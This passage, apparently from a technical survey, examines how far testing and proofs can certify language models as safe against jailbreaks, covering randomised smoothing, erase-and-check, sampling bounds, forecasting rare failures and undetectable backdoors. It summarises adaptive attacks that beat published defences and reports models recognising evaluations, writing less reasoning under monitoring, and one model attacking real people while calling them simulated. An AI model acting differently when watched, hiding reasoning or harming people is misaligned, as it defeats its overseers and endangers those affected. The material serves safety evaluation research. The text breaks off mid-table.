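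Someone with access to a network's weights can calculate an upper limit on its sensitivity by multiplying and adding limits for its parts, but for ordinary language models the result is far too loose. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained small language models under a constraint that keeps the limit low. A model with a limit below 10 predicted 21 per cent of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4 per cent for an unconstrained one. A model that matched the unconstrained accuracy had a limit of 10²⁶⁴. That model's true sensitivity is probably much lower, because its internal values stayed small in practice, but a certificate can use only a proven limit.

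*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) takes another formal approach, checking whole regions of harmful inputs instead of single prompts. It examined three classifiers that screen text for toxicity, the largest based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In every configuration, it found parts of the harmful region that the classifier failed to block. A classifier that blocks every example in a test set may therefore still fail on inputs between those examples.

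### Randomised smoothing

A developer can build smoothness into the defender instead of guessing how smooth the model is. Randomised smoothing does this by judging many randomly altered copies of each prompt rather than the prompt itself. Researchers first used it to protect image classifiers. Chen and colleagues apply it to a detector, a language model that labels prompts as harmful or harmless.

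1. Make many copies of the prompt, and in each copy hide every token independently with probability β.
2. Run the detector on each copy. The smoothed score is the probability that it labels a copy harmful.
3. Suppose an attacker replaces *d* tokens of a harmful prompt. With probability βᵈ, a copy hides all the replaced tokens, and it then looks exactly like a copy of the original prompt.
4. In the worst case, the detector is wrong about all the other copies.

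If the original prompt scores *p*, the altered prompt must therefore score at least

*p* − (1 − βᵈ).

This bound holds for any detector. Changing a single token can still completely change the detector's output, but the average over copies cannot change by more than the formula allows.

Chen and colleagues hide each token with probability 0.1 and block a prompt if its score is at least 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000. If the original prompt scores 1, the formula guarantees a score of at least 0.0001 after four replacements, but only 0.00001 after five, which is below the threshold. This version can therefore certify at most four replacements. For a detector based on GPT-4o, it certified an average of 2.00 replacements over 50 harmful requests. A version that replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them averaged 2.02.

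The certificate covers replacing about two tokens, anywhere in one particular harmful request, with any other tokens. It does not cover added or deleted tokens, a rewording of the whole request, or a different request. A 12-token request with a vocabulary of 50,257 allows about 167 billion two-token replacements. Chen and colleagues estimated each request's score from a million altered copies, so a million runs of the detector cover far more prompts than anyone could test, though almost all of those prompts are the same request with two words garbled.

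A much larger radius would make little sense for short requests. Chen and colleagues estimate that changing about three tokens is enough, on average, to make these requests harmless, so a detector certified for more changes than that would have to block harmless prompts.

The low threshold is also a problem, but raising it to 0.1 or 0.5 reduces the average certified radius to zero. Because the detector must block a prompt when one garbled copy in 22,000 looks harmful, it must almost never raise a false alarm on copies of harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using a set of harmless prompts but did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. Running the smoothed detector also takes a lot of computation. If an attacked prompt scores only 0.0001, the detector needs about 30,000 copies for a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one. According to *Randomized Smoothing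 Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), computing such certificates generally takes tens to hundreds of thousands of altered copies per input.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger radius of 14.6 tokens for a Llama 3 model that sees a random 70 per cent of each prompt's tokens. The theorem behind this figure is wrong. If ρ is the probability that a copy of the prompt hides every changed token, the theorem requires the majority label to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof shows that the lead must exceed 2(1 − ρ). With one changed token, ρ is 0.3 and the lead must exceed 1.4. The lead cannot be greater than 1, so the method cannot certify even one changed token at this setting.

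With a majority vote, the model becomes less useful as the number of changes the corrected formula can certify rises. If the model is given 30 per cent of the tokens, the formula can certify one change. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, accuracy on a general-knowledge exam was then 56 per cent, compared with 68 per cent when the model was given 90 per cent of the tokens. At 10 per cent of the tokens, the formula can certify up to six changes, but accuracy falls to 34 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

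### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, delete tokens instead of adding random noise. In the simplest case, an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The defence runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter recognises that prompt, the defence blocks it whatever suffix of up to 20 tokens the attacker adds.

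With Llama 2 as the filter, the defence is certified to catch 92 per cent of 520 harmful prompts, whatever the suffix, and it passed 97 per cent of harmless ones. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of this length. The defence covers all of them with 21 runs of the filter. Unlike smoothing, it gives a useful guarantee with a modest number of runs.

The number of checks rises quickly if the attacker can put the extra tokens elsewhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the defence needs about 1,800 checks to cover a block of up to 20 tokens inserted anywhere, and more than 10²⁰ if the attacker can scatter those tokens. Kumar and colleagues tested at most six scattered tokens, which took 28 seconds per prompt even with a small, fast filter.

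The 92 per cent is an average over prompts. The filter missed the other 8 per cent even without a suffix, and an attacker who knows this can send one of those. The filter's worst-case failure rate is then close to 100 per cent, although the model behind it may still refuse. Erase-and-check removes the need to test suffixes, but the evaluator still has to test every way of phrasing a harmful request. The same is true of smoothing, which protects a small neighbourhood around each request that the detector already recognises.

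Attackers now have little reason to stay inside these neighbourhoods. Pratap and colleagues' fluent jailbreaks put the harmful intent in the meaning of the whole prompt instead of a removable suffix. Averaged over the six models, they succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time with no defence, 13.2 per cent with erase-and-check and 15.2 per cent with SmoothLLM, although the attackers did not try to adapt to the defences. The theorems never covered such attacks, so these results do not contradict them.

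### Restricting what an attacker can do

Another option is to shrink the attack space until an evaluator can list every input. Suppose a model receives input only through a form with five menus of ten options each, and ordinary software rejects anything else. The form allows 100,000 inputs. If the model always gives the same reply to the same input, 100,000 runs reveal its exact worst-case failure rate. If its replies vary, 59 clean trials of each input certify a worst-case failure rate of at most 5 per cent, which takes 5.9 million runs. Adding one free-text box that accepts ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would raise the number of inputs to 10⁵⁵.

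Most applications need free text somewhere, but a developer can still restrict what the text can cause. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system in which fixed code outside the model decides which task to perform and whether to take any action, such as sending an email. The code bases these decisions only on where each input came from. A web page, for example, has less authority than the operator's instructions, whatever text it contains.

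Because there are only a few levels of trust, Shkolnikov could check all 8,729 configurations of inputs up to a certain depth. An untrusted source could not change the task or authorise an action in any of them, and a short mathematical argument extends this result to any depth. The proof covers every possible text, including attacks nobody has thought of, because these decisions do not depend on the text. It assumes that the code works as designed, that inputs carry the right labels and that the operator is honest.

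The proof does not cover what the model writes, for which Shkolnikov reports only measured rates. The system resisted 94 per cent of injected instructions in an ordinary test and 87 per cent when another model adapted its attacks to the defence. In one failure, the system was asked to summarise the relationship between two characters but wrote a haiku instead. That is harmless, but an attacker who gets past the defence could change the wording of an email that the system has permission to send. A proof about actions gives no protection when the text itself is the danger, as with instructions for a weapon.

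## What random testing certifies, and against which attackers

An evaluator who can't bound untried attacks can still draw attacks at random and report an upper limit on the average failure rate. Zhang and Sandholm's certificate is valid however the evaluator chooses what to play, because it assigns the worst possible payoff to every unexplored part of the game. Random testing instead weights each untried attack by the evaluator's chance of drawing it. This gives a much lower limit, but it applies only to attackers who choose their attacks in roughly the same way as the evaluator.

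Suppose there are a million possible prompts, and an evaluator draws 10,000 at random and sees no failure. The test puts the average failure rate at no more than about 0.03 per cent, but the certified worst-case failure rate is still 100 per cent because at least 99 per cent of the prompts are untried. If 300 of the million prompts always caused a failure and the rest never did, the average failure rate would be 0.03 per cent, but an attacker who knew one of the 300 would always succeed.

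### The rule of three

The figure of 0.03 per cent comes from a short calculation. In each trial, the evaluator draws an attack from the test distribution, runs it once and scores the result. Let *p* be the probability of failure in such a trial, averaged over the choice of attack and the randomness in the model's reply. Then *n* independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability is 0.05:

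*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ ln 20/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model fails none of n independent random trials, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Kaur applies the rule to the sizes of public benchmarks: the limit is 0.57 per cent after 520 prompts without a failure and 0.14 per cent after 2,100. A single failure in 10,000 trials raises the limit only from 0.03 to about 0.047 per cent.

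The trials have to be independent, and test prompts often aren't, because testers write many of them from the same template. If the model fails on one prompt from a template, it is more likely to fail on the others. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 0.1 per cent. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and prefers to model the correlation itself.

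The report also has to define a trial. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which describes four failures among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, so the card gives a failure rate per prompt but not per reply, which is the unit users receive.

### From the test distribution to an attacker

Real attackers prefer some attacks to others, and the limit can be extended to them if their preferences aren't too strong. Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that the tester draws attack *x*, *P*(*x*) the probability that the attacker uses it, and *f*(*x*) its success rate. Suppose that *P*(*x*) is at most *K* times *Q*(*x*) for every attack. Then the attacker's overall success rate is

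Σ *P*(*x*)*f*(*x*) ≤ *K* Σ *Q*(*x*)*f*(*x*) = *Kp*.

After *n* clean trials, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the attacker succeeds at most about 3*K*/*n* of the time. The table shows this bound for 10,000 clean trials drawn evenly from the million prompts.

| Attacker | *K* | Limit on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Draws evenly from all million prompts | 1 | 0.03% |
| Draws evenly from 10,000 of them | 100 | 3% |
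| Draws evenly from 1,000 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Draws evenly from 300 | 3,333 | 100% |
| Always sends the same prompt | 1,000,000 | 100% |

Above a *K* of about 3,300, the clean run gives no information about the attacker's success rate. The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, because all 300 working prompts might be among the attacker's 1,000, and the attacker would then succeed exactly 30 per cent of the time.

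A worst-case claim has to cover the attacker in the last row. To lower the limit for that attacker to 5 per cent, the evaluator needs about 60 million clean trials, or 60 for each prompt. Testing every prompt in turn took 59 clean trials of each, so random sampling saves no trials when the claim is about the worst case.

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who makes *N* draws from the test distribution and keeps the best. The attacker can keep an attack *x* only if it was among the *N* draws, which has probability at most *NQ*(*x*). The attacker's *K* is therefore at most *N*, even if the attacker knows the true success rate of every attack drawn. If the attacker instead tries all *N* and needs only one to work, the success rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is also at most *Np*. With a limit of 0.0003 on *p* and a thousand draws, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26 per cent, and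 *Np* gives 30 per cent.

A clean random test offers little reassurance about an attacker who makes as many draws as the tester did. The largest failure rate the evaluator can't rule out is the rate at which *n* trials have only a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures, so such an attacker could succeed up to 95 per cent of the time.

### Choosing the test distribution

An evaluator can keep *K* small for particular attackers by building the test distribution from them. Suppose ten programs write attacks, and each test prompt is equally likely to come from any of the ten. *K* is then at most 10 for each program and for any attacker who mixes them in other proportions. After 10,000 clean trials, none of these attackers can succeed more than 0.3 per cent of the time. This bound covers an enormous number of possible prompts, but it doesn't cover an attacker who runs one of the programs ten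 thousand times and sends only the most promising result.

A value of *K* is much harder to justify for an attacker the evaluator hasn't modelled, because small differences in token probabilities multiply over the length of a prompt. If an attacker model is at most 1.5 times as likely as the test generator to choose any next token, its *K* can reach 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, after 20 tokens. A *K* that large makes 10,000 clean trials uninformative, even though the two generators might produce similar-looking text.

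If the attacker uses a prompt that the tester could never have drawn, *K* is infinite. We can still set a useful limit if such prompts are rare. Suppose they make up a share η of the attacker's prompts, and *K* is calculated for the rest. The limit is then 3*K*/*n* + η, because the prompts that the tester could never have drawn might work every time. If they make up one in five of the attacker's prompts, the limit can't fall below 20 per cent.

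Data on real attackers might help estimate *K* and η, but little is public. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 ordinary user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, but they might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of adversarial traffic that could be used to check.

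### The evidential ceiling

Kaur also asks how far a test result should change someone's mind. The analysis compares two hypotheses about a model: an elevated failure rate *p*ᵤ, and an acceptable rate that is some fraction *r* of it. A clean run of *n* trials multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *rp*ᵤ)]ⁿ.

The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which a single result can change these odds within a given testing budget. A run with no failures is the strongest evidence of safety a benchmark can provide.

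Two theorems follow from the formula. If the evaluator wants a clean run to multiply the odds by τ or less, and can afford at most *N* independent trials, the boundary lies at an elevated rate of about

−ln τ/(*N*(1 − *r*)).

A feasible number of clean trials is enough above this rate but not below it, however varied the prompts are. With 100,000 trials, *r* = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 72,000. Those settings require only that a clean run halve the odds. For the same number of trials to cut the odds a hundredfold, the elevated rate has to be above about one in 11,000.

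Kaur argues against dismissing benchmarks altogether, and the numbers support this for common failures. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. If the elevated failure rate is 1 per cent and the acceptable rate is 0.5 per cent, 520 prompts without a failure cut the odds that the model has the elevated rate rather than the acceptable one about fourteenfold. A single failure among the 520 would still cut them about sevenfold, because the elevated rate predicts about five failures.

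With rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same clean run cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, while a single failure raises them by a factor of 1.5. For rarer failures, the clean run barely changes the odds. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks in those categories and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The formula also applies to a red-team campaign if the campaign's chances of success against an unsafe model and an acceptable one replace the two failure rates. If a skilled team would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time, a failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A benchmark on which an unsafe model fails 0.1 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 0.05 per cent needs about 4,400 prompts in a row without a failure to cut the odds as much.

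A failed attack campaign is evidence that a model is acceptable only if the team breaks unsafe models more often than acceptable ones. A team that breaks 90 per cent of both provides no evidence when it fails, despite its high success rate. If it breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by less than one failed campaign would if the rates were 90 and 10 per cent. Kaur therefore wants evaluators to report both rates. Estimating the first requires running the campaign against a reference model known to be unsafe. The second is harder to estimate because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

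This improves on counting prompts, but a failed campaign is still evidence only against weaknesses that the team would probably have found. If the model has one isolated jailbreak, or a hidden trigger that someone planted in training, the team is about as likely to fail as it would be against a safe model, so its failure barely changes the odds that the model is safe.

### Attackers who search

Published defences have often looked safe on a fixed set of attacks and then failed against people who set out to break them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The attacks were adapted to each defence and came from automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They succeeded more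 than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that changed the wording of the model's instructions had let through as few as 1 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an adaptive search raised this to over 95 per cent.

The original results may all have been accurate. A fixed list gives zero probability to every prompt that isn't on it, so *K* is infinite for an attacker who writes new prompts. Nasr and colleagues say that real attacks will "inevitably be out of distribution" because attackers can always try something new.

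Their own attacks give only lower bounds. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

More recent models show a similar gap. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed prompts with an automated tester that uses each result to decide what to try next, on seven models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The adaptive tester found a higher failure rate for every model with a fixed-prompt baseline. The gap was largest for models acting as agents with tools, where the fixed prompts produced almost no failures.

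In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and had each of the seven models write attacks and judge replies. Fixed prompts produced failure rates between 0 and 5.5 per cent, depending on the judge. Adaptive attacks produced rates between 8 and 77 per cent across the 49 pairings of attacker and judge. The choice of attacker mattered far more than the choice of judge. Averaged over the judges, the weakest attacker found failures in 13 per cent of its tests and the strongest in 58 per cent.

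These percentages shouldn't be read as estimates of how often Kimi fails. The adaptive tester returns to subjects where it has already found failures, so its failure rate depends on what it happened to find earlier, and the rule of three doesn't apply to its trials. "Failure" here also includes false claims and needless refusals, not only harmful answers. But the experiment does show that a low failure rate on fixed prompts is weak evidence of how the model will do against an attacker who learns from its replies.

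### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed, but a trial without a failure can still be a near miss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to predict failures that testing is too small to catch. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses nearly every time might still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

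1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test set. For each, estimate the share of all prompts that would score higher.
3. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives reasons to expect a line for many distributions.
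4. Extend the line to the share 1/*n* to predict the highest score among *n* prompts in deployment.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, an evaluator who has not yet seen a failure can predict that the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 0.2 per cent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

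Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

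This is impressive for a forecast but would be inadequate as a safety limit. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent limit may be too low at most 5 per cent of the time. Even an unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time. An evaluator could add a margin based on past errors, but that margin would be reliable only if future errors were of the same kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give reasons to doubt that. They used the same method to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word when given real user prompts marked as toxic. The method under-predicted the worst case for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

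The forecast error has three parts. Random variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the true relationship can make it too high or too low. Rare kinds of prompts that appear in deployment but not in the test set make it too low. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. The scores of the other prompts may not reveal that such prompts exist. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its scores on common prompts predict its worst ones, rather than changing the forecasting method. In a test where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold on new prompts.

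Elicitation probabilities can also be hard to measure without access to the model's weights. Estimating a probability near one in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of replies to a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, needed only about 500 replies because they sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrected for the difference, but building that version requires the weights. They also had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent with the most effective of 25 rewordings. A low measured probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings.

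Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts of the worst case on unseen prompts. But they divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random between the test set and the simulated deployment, so nearly every request would have had rewordings in both. That test doesn't cover an attacker with a new request or a new way of disguising an old one.

### Forecasting repeated attempts

A related problem is forecasting how often an attacker will succeed when allowed many attempts at each request. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. Averaged over many requests, this probability often falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of *k*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the slower fall to requests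 with very small values of *p*, for which attacks keep failing long after they have succeeded on the others. One Llama 3 model had no such requests, and the average success rate of attacks on it rose faster than a power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecast. They fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the success rates of different requests. If *A*(*n*) is the share of requests that an attacker breaks within *n* attempts, their formula predicts

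*A*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *A*(*n*))(*n*/*N*)^α,

where α comes from the fitted curve. If an attacker breaks half the requests in 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts 75 per cent for 1,000 attempts. In their experiments, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

The fitted curve describes one attack method, one model, one judge and one set of requests, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may change if the requests do. Which of two attack methods is more successful can also depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the prompt did worse than another method on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Researchers also don't fully agree about the curve's shape. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates don't follow a clean power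 law, and that an apparent switch to faster growth after many attempts may only reflect the limited size of the datasets.

The forecast depends most on the requests with the least data. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, we can conclude from the rule of three only that its success rate is probably below 3 per cent. An attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed if the rate were 3 per cent, but never if it were zero. The test results are the same in both cases, so the forecast has to rely on the fitted curve to estimate how many requests of each kind there are.

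## Whether the tested model is the deployed model

All the bounds so far describe the model that evaluators tested. Applying them to the model that people use also requires the fourth premise, that the two behave alike. In Zhang and Sandholm's proof, this is the assumption that every chance node has a fixed distribution. The sampling margin treats each visit to a node as another draw from that distribution. This is true of a shuffled deck, whose cards stay the same, but the distribution of a language model's replies may change.

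A small change to the model after testing raises the certified failure rate only slightly, provided someone can bound the change. Suppose that, after any possible conversation, the probability that the next reply falls in any given set differs between the tested and deployed models by at most τ. An attack that involves *T* replies and succeeds with probability at most 0.05 on the tested model then succeeds with probability at most 0.05 + *T*τ on the deployed one. However, black-box tests can't bound τ, because the replies to a single untried prompt could have changed completely.

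### Failures that depend on a rare context

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that respond exactly as a safe model would except on certain inputs, called triggers. For example, snow is the trigger for a self-driving car that was tested with little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of triggers among test inputs, δ their share in deployment, and *L* the difference in failure rate between triggers and other inputs.

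Suppose an evaluator draws *m* inputs at random from the test distribution and uses the replies to estimate the average failure rate in deployment. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe, the expected error is at least

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The argument has three steps.

1. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, the test contains no trigger, and the safe and unsafe models then produce the same replies.
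2. The evaluator has to give the same estimate for both, although their failure rates in deployment differ by at least δ*L*.
3. The two errors therefore add up to at least δ*L*, so they average at least half of that. (Srivastava's proof takes a less direct route and ends with a quarter.)

Suppose a model fails on every trigger input and on no others. If triggers make up one in 1,000 test inputs but half of deployment inputs, the deployed model fails 50 per cent of the time.

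| Random tests | Chance of seeing no trigger | Lower bound on the expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 11.3 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 37% | 4.6 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.6 |

Srivastava calculates that 2,996 tests have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one trigger, and 4,606 tests have a 99 per cent chance. *K*, defined earlier for attackers who favour some prompts, is at least δ/ε, which is 500 here, so the rule of three gives no useful limit after 1,000 clean trials.

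An adaptive evaluator may choose any input, based on all the earlier replies. For this case, Srivastava picks the triggers at random so that every input has probability ε of being one. An evaluator who tries *m* inputs then finds a trigger with probability at most *m*ε, however cleverly they choose. The lower bound on the error becomes

(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

With ε at one in a million, 10,000 tests and *L* = 1, this lower bound on the error is only about one in 4 million, because it concerns the average failure rate. Randomly placed triggers are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing, so even the unsafe model fails only about once in a million inputs. But its worst-case failure rate is 100 per cent, and the evaluator has at least a 99 per cent chance of missing every trigger. Applying the same proof to the worst-case failure rate repeats the needle argument with many needles instead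 of one. It replaces ε*L*/4 with *L*/4, which raises the lower bound on the error to about 25 percentage points.

Srivastava designed these models to be as hard to test as possible, and notes that the bounds don't imply ordinary training produces such models.

### Backdoors that tests can't find

Someone might also plant triggers on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a model can give it a backdoor that no feasible amount of black-box testing will reveal. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

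Srivastava gives a related result in which the triggers come from the deployment environment. It uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. The model's unsafe behaviour depends on a relation between two parts of the input that only the key's holder can produce at will. Every input in deployment can then be a trigger, so δ = 1, while a random test input is a trigger with negligible probability. A tester with realistic computing power and no key can tell the unsafe model from a safe one barely better than by guessing.

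This theorem requires that the tester cannot compute the function even in its easy direction, a condition Srivastava states explicitly. The condition is strong, since public-key cryptography normally makes the easy direction public. The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the function's outputs are unpredictable. A function can be hard to reverse in general and still have one input whose output is the same under every key, which would give the tester a trigger. Other cryptographic tools can provide unpredictable outputs, so the conclusion is still plausible.

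### What access to the weights changes

The lower bounds hold because the safe and unsafe models reply identically except on the triggers. Their weights differ, so an evaluator who can read the weights may be able to tell the models apart, but only if they know what to look for.

Srivastava assumes that the evaluator has a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and guesses whether the current input is a trigger. If the probe recognises a share α₁ of triggers and correctly passes a share α₀ of other inputs, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. According to the theorem, the evaluator can estimate the average failure rate in deployment to within *e*, with probability of error η, from

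18 ln(12/η)/(γ²*e*²)

deployment inputs and the same number of test inputs. For a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input, an error of 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 62,000 of each.

The theorem assumes that the model has only two internal states, that the evaluator knows the probe's error rates, and that the evaluator has a sample of deployment inputs. The second assumption is hard to meet, because measuring how often the probe misses triggers requires examples of triggers, which the tests failed to find. The third makes the probe largely unnecessary, because an evaluator with deployment inputs can run the model on them and score the replies. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 inputs are enough for the same accuracy. Most of the improvement over the black-box bounds thus comes from seeing deployment data, and neither method bounds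 the worst-case failure rate.

Reading the weights doesn't always expose a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors for one simple kind of network that even someone with the complete network and its training data can't detect. Srivastava also points out that worst-case triggers don't necessarily leave the patterns in weights or internal activity that existing detection methods rely on.

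### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use has a natural trigger, which is almost absent from tests and almost always present in deployment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks this ability in its tests of new models. Its report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than expected. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

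That figure measures how often the model raised the question, not whether it concluded it was in a test or acted differently as a result. It comes from one test of a pre-release version, and it would mean less if the model raised the question just as often in ordinary use.

Anthropic has published a measure of test awareness that is more closely tied to behaviour. Investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the judge found a link in the readings between awareness of a test and a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36 per cent, Mythos 5.1 in 35 per cent and Opus 5 in 32 per cent. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the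 direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

For a certificate, it matters which way a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. It may take more care than usual, which makes the measured failure rate too low, or it may decide that nobody can really get hurt and take less care. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

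A clean result is harder to interpret. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent for an earlier Mythos model. Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain such an improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the better behaviour of newer models.

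Suppose evaluators have certified that an attack works at most 5 per cent of the time, but in a share *w* of the playthroughs the model recognised the test and behaved perfectly for that reason. If it behaved in the rest as it does in deployment, the attack's success rate in deployment could be as high as 5/(1 − *w*) per cent. For *w* = 0.43, the limit would be 8.8 per cent. For *w* = 0.96, the formula would give 125 per cent, so the certificate would set no limit. Nobody has shown that recognition has such a strong effect, and both values of *w* come from other kinds of test. But evaluators issuing a certificate have to assume the worst until someone measures the effect.

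Evaluators can estimate how much the signs of a test change the model's failure rate by running the same attacks with and without those signs. The comparison covers only the signs they thought to remove. Sorting the transcripts by whether the model mentions a test isn't enough, because a model can recognise a test without saying so, as Anthropic reports Mythos 5 sometimes does. There is some evidence that models act differently when observed. As 凤凰网 also reports, OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

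### New versions, filters and tools

Developers also change their models openly, and a newer version isn't always harder to attack. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests with two automated attacks. One attack searches a branching tree of rewritten prompts, guided by the target's replies. The other rewrites the request once to make it persuasive and uses no feedback. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models classified the reply as harmful.

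| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
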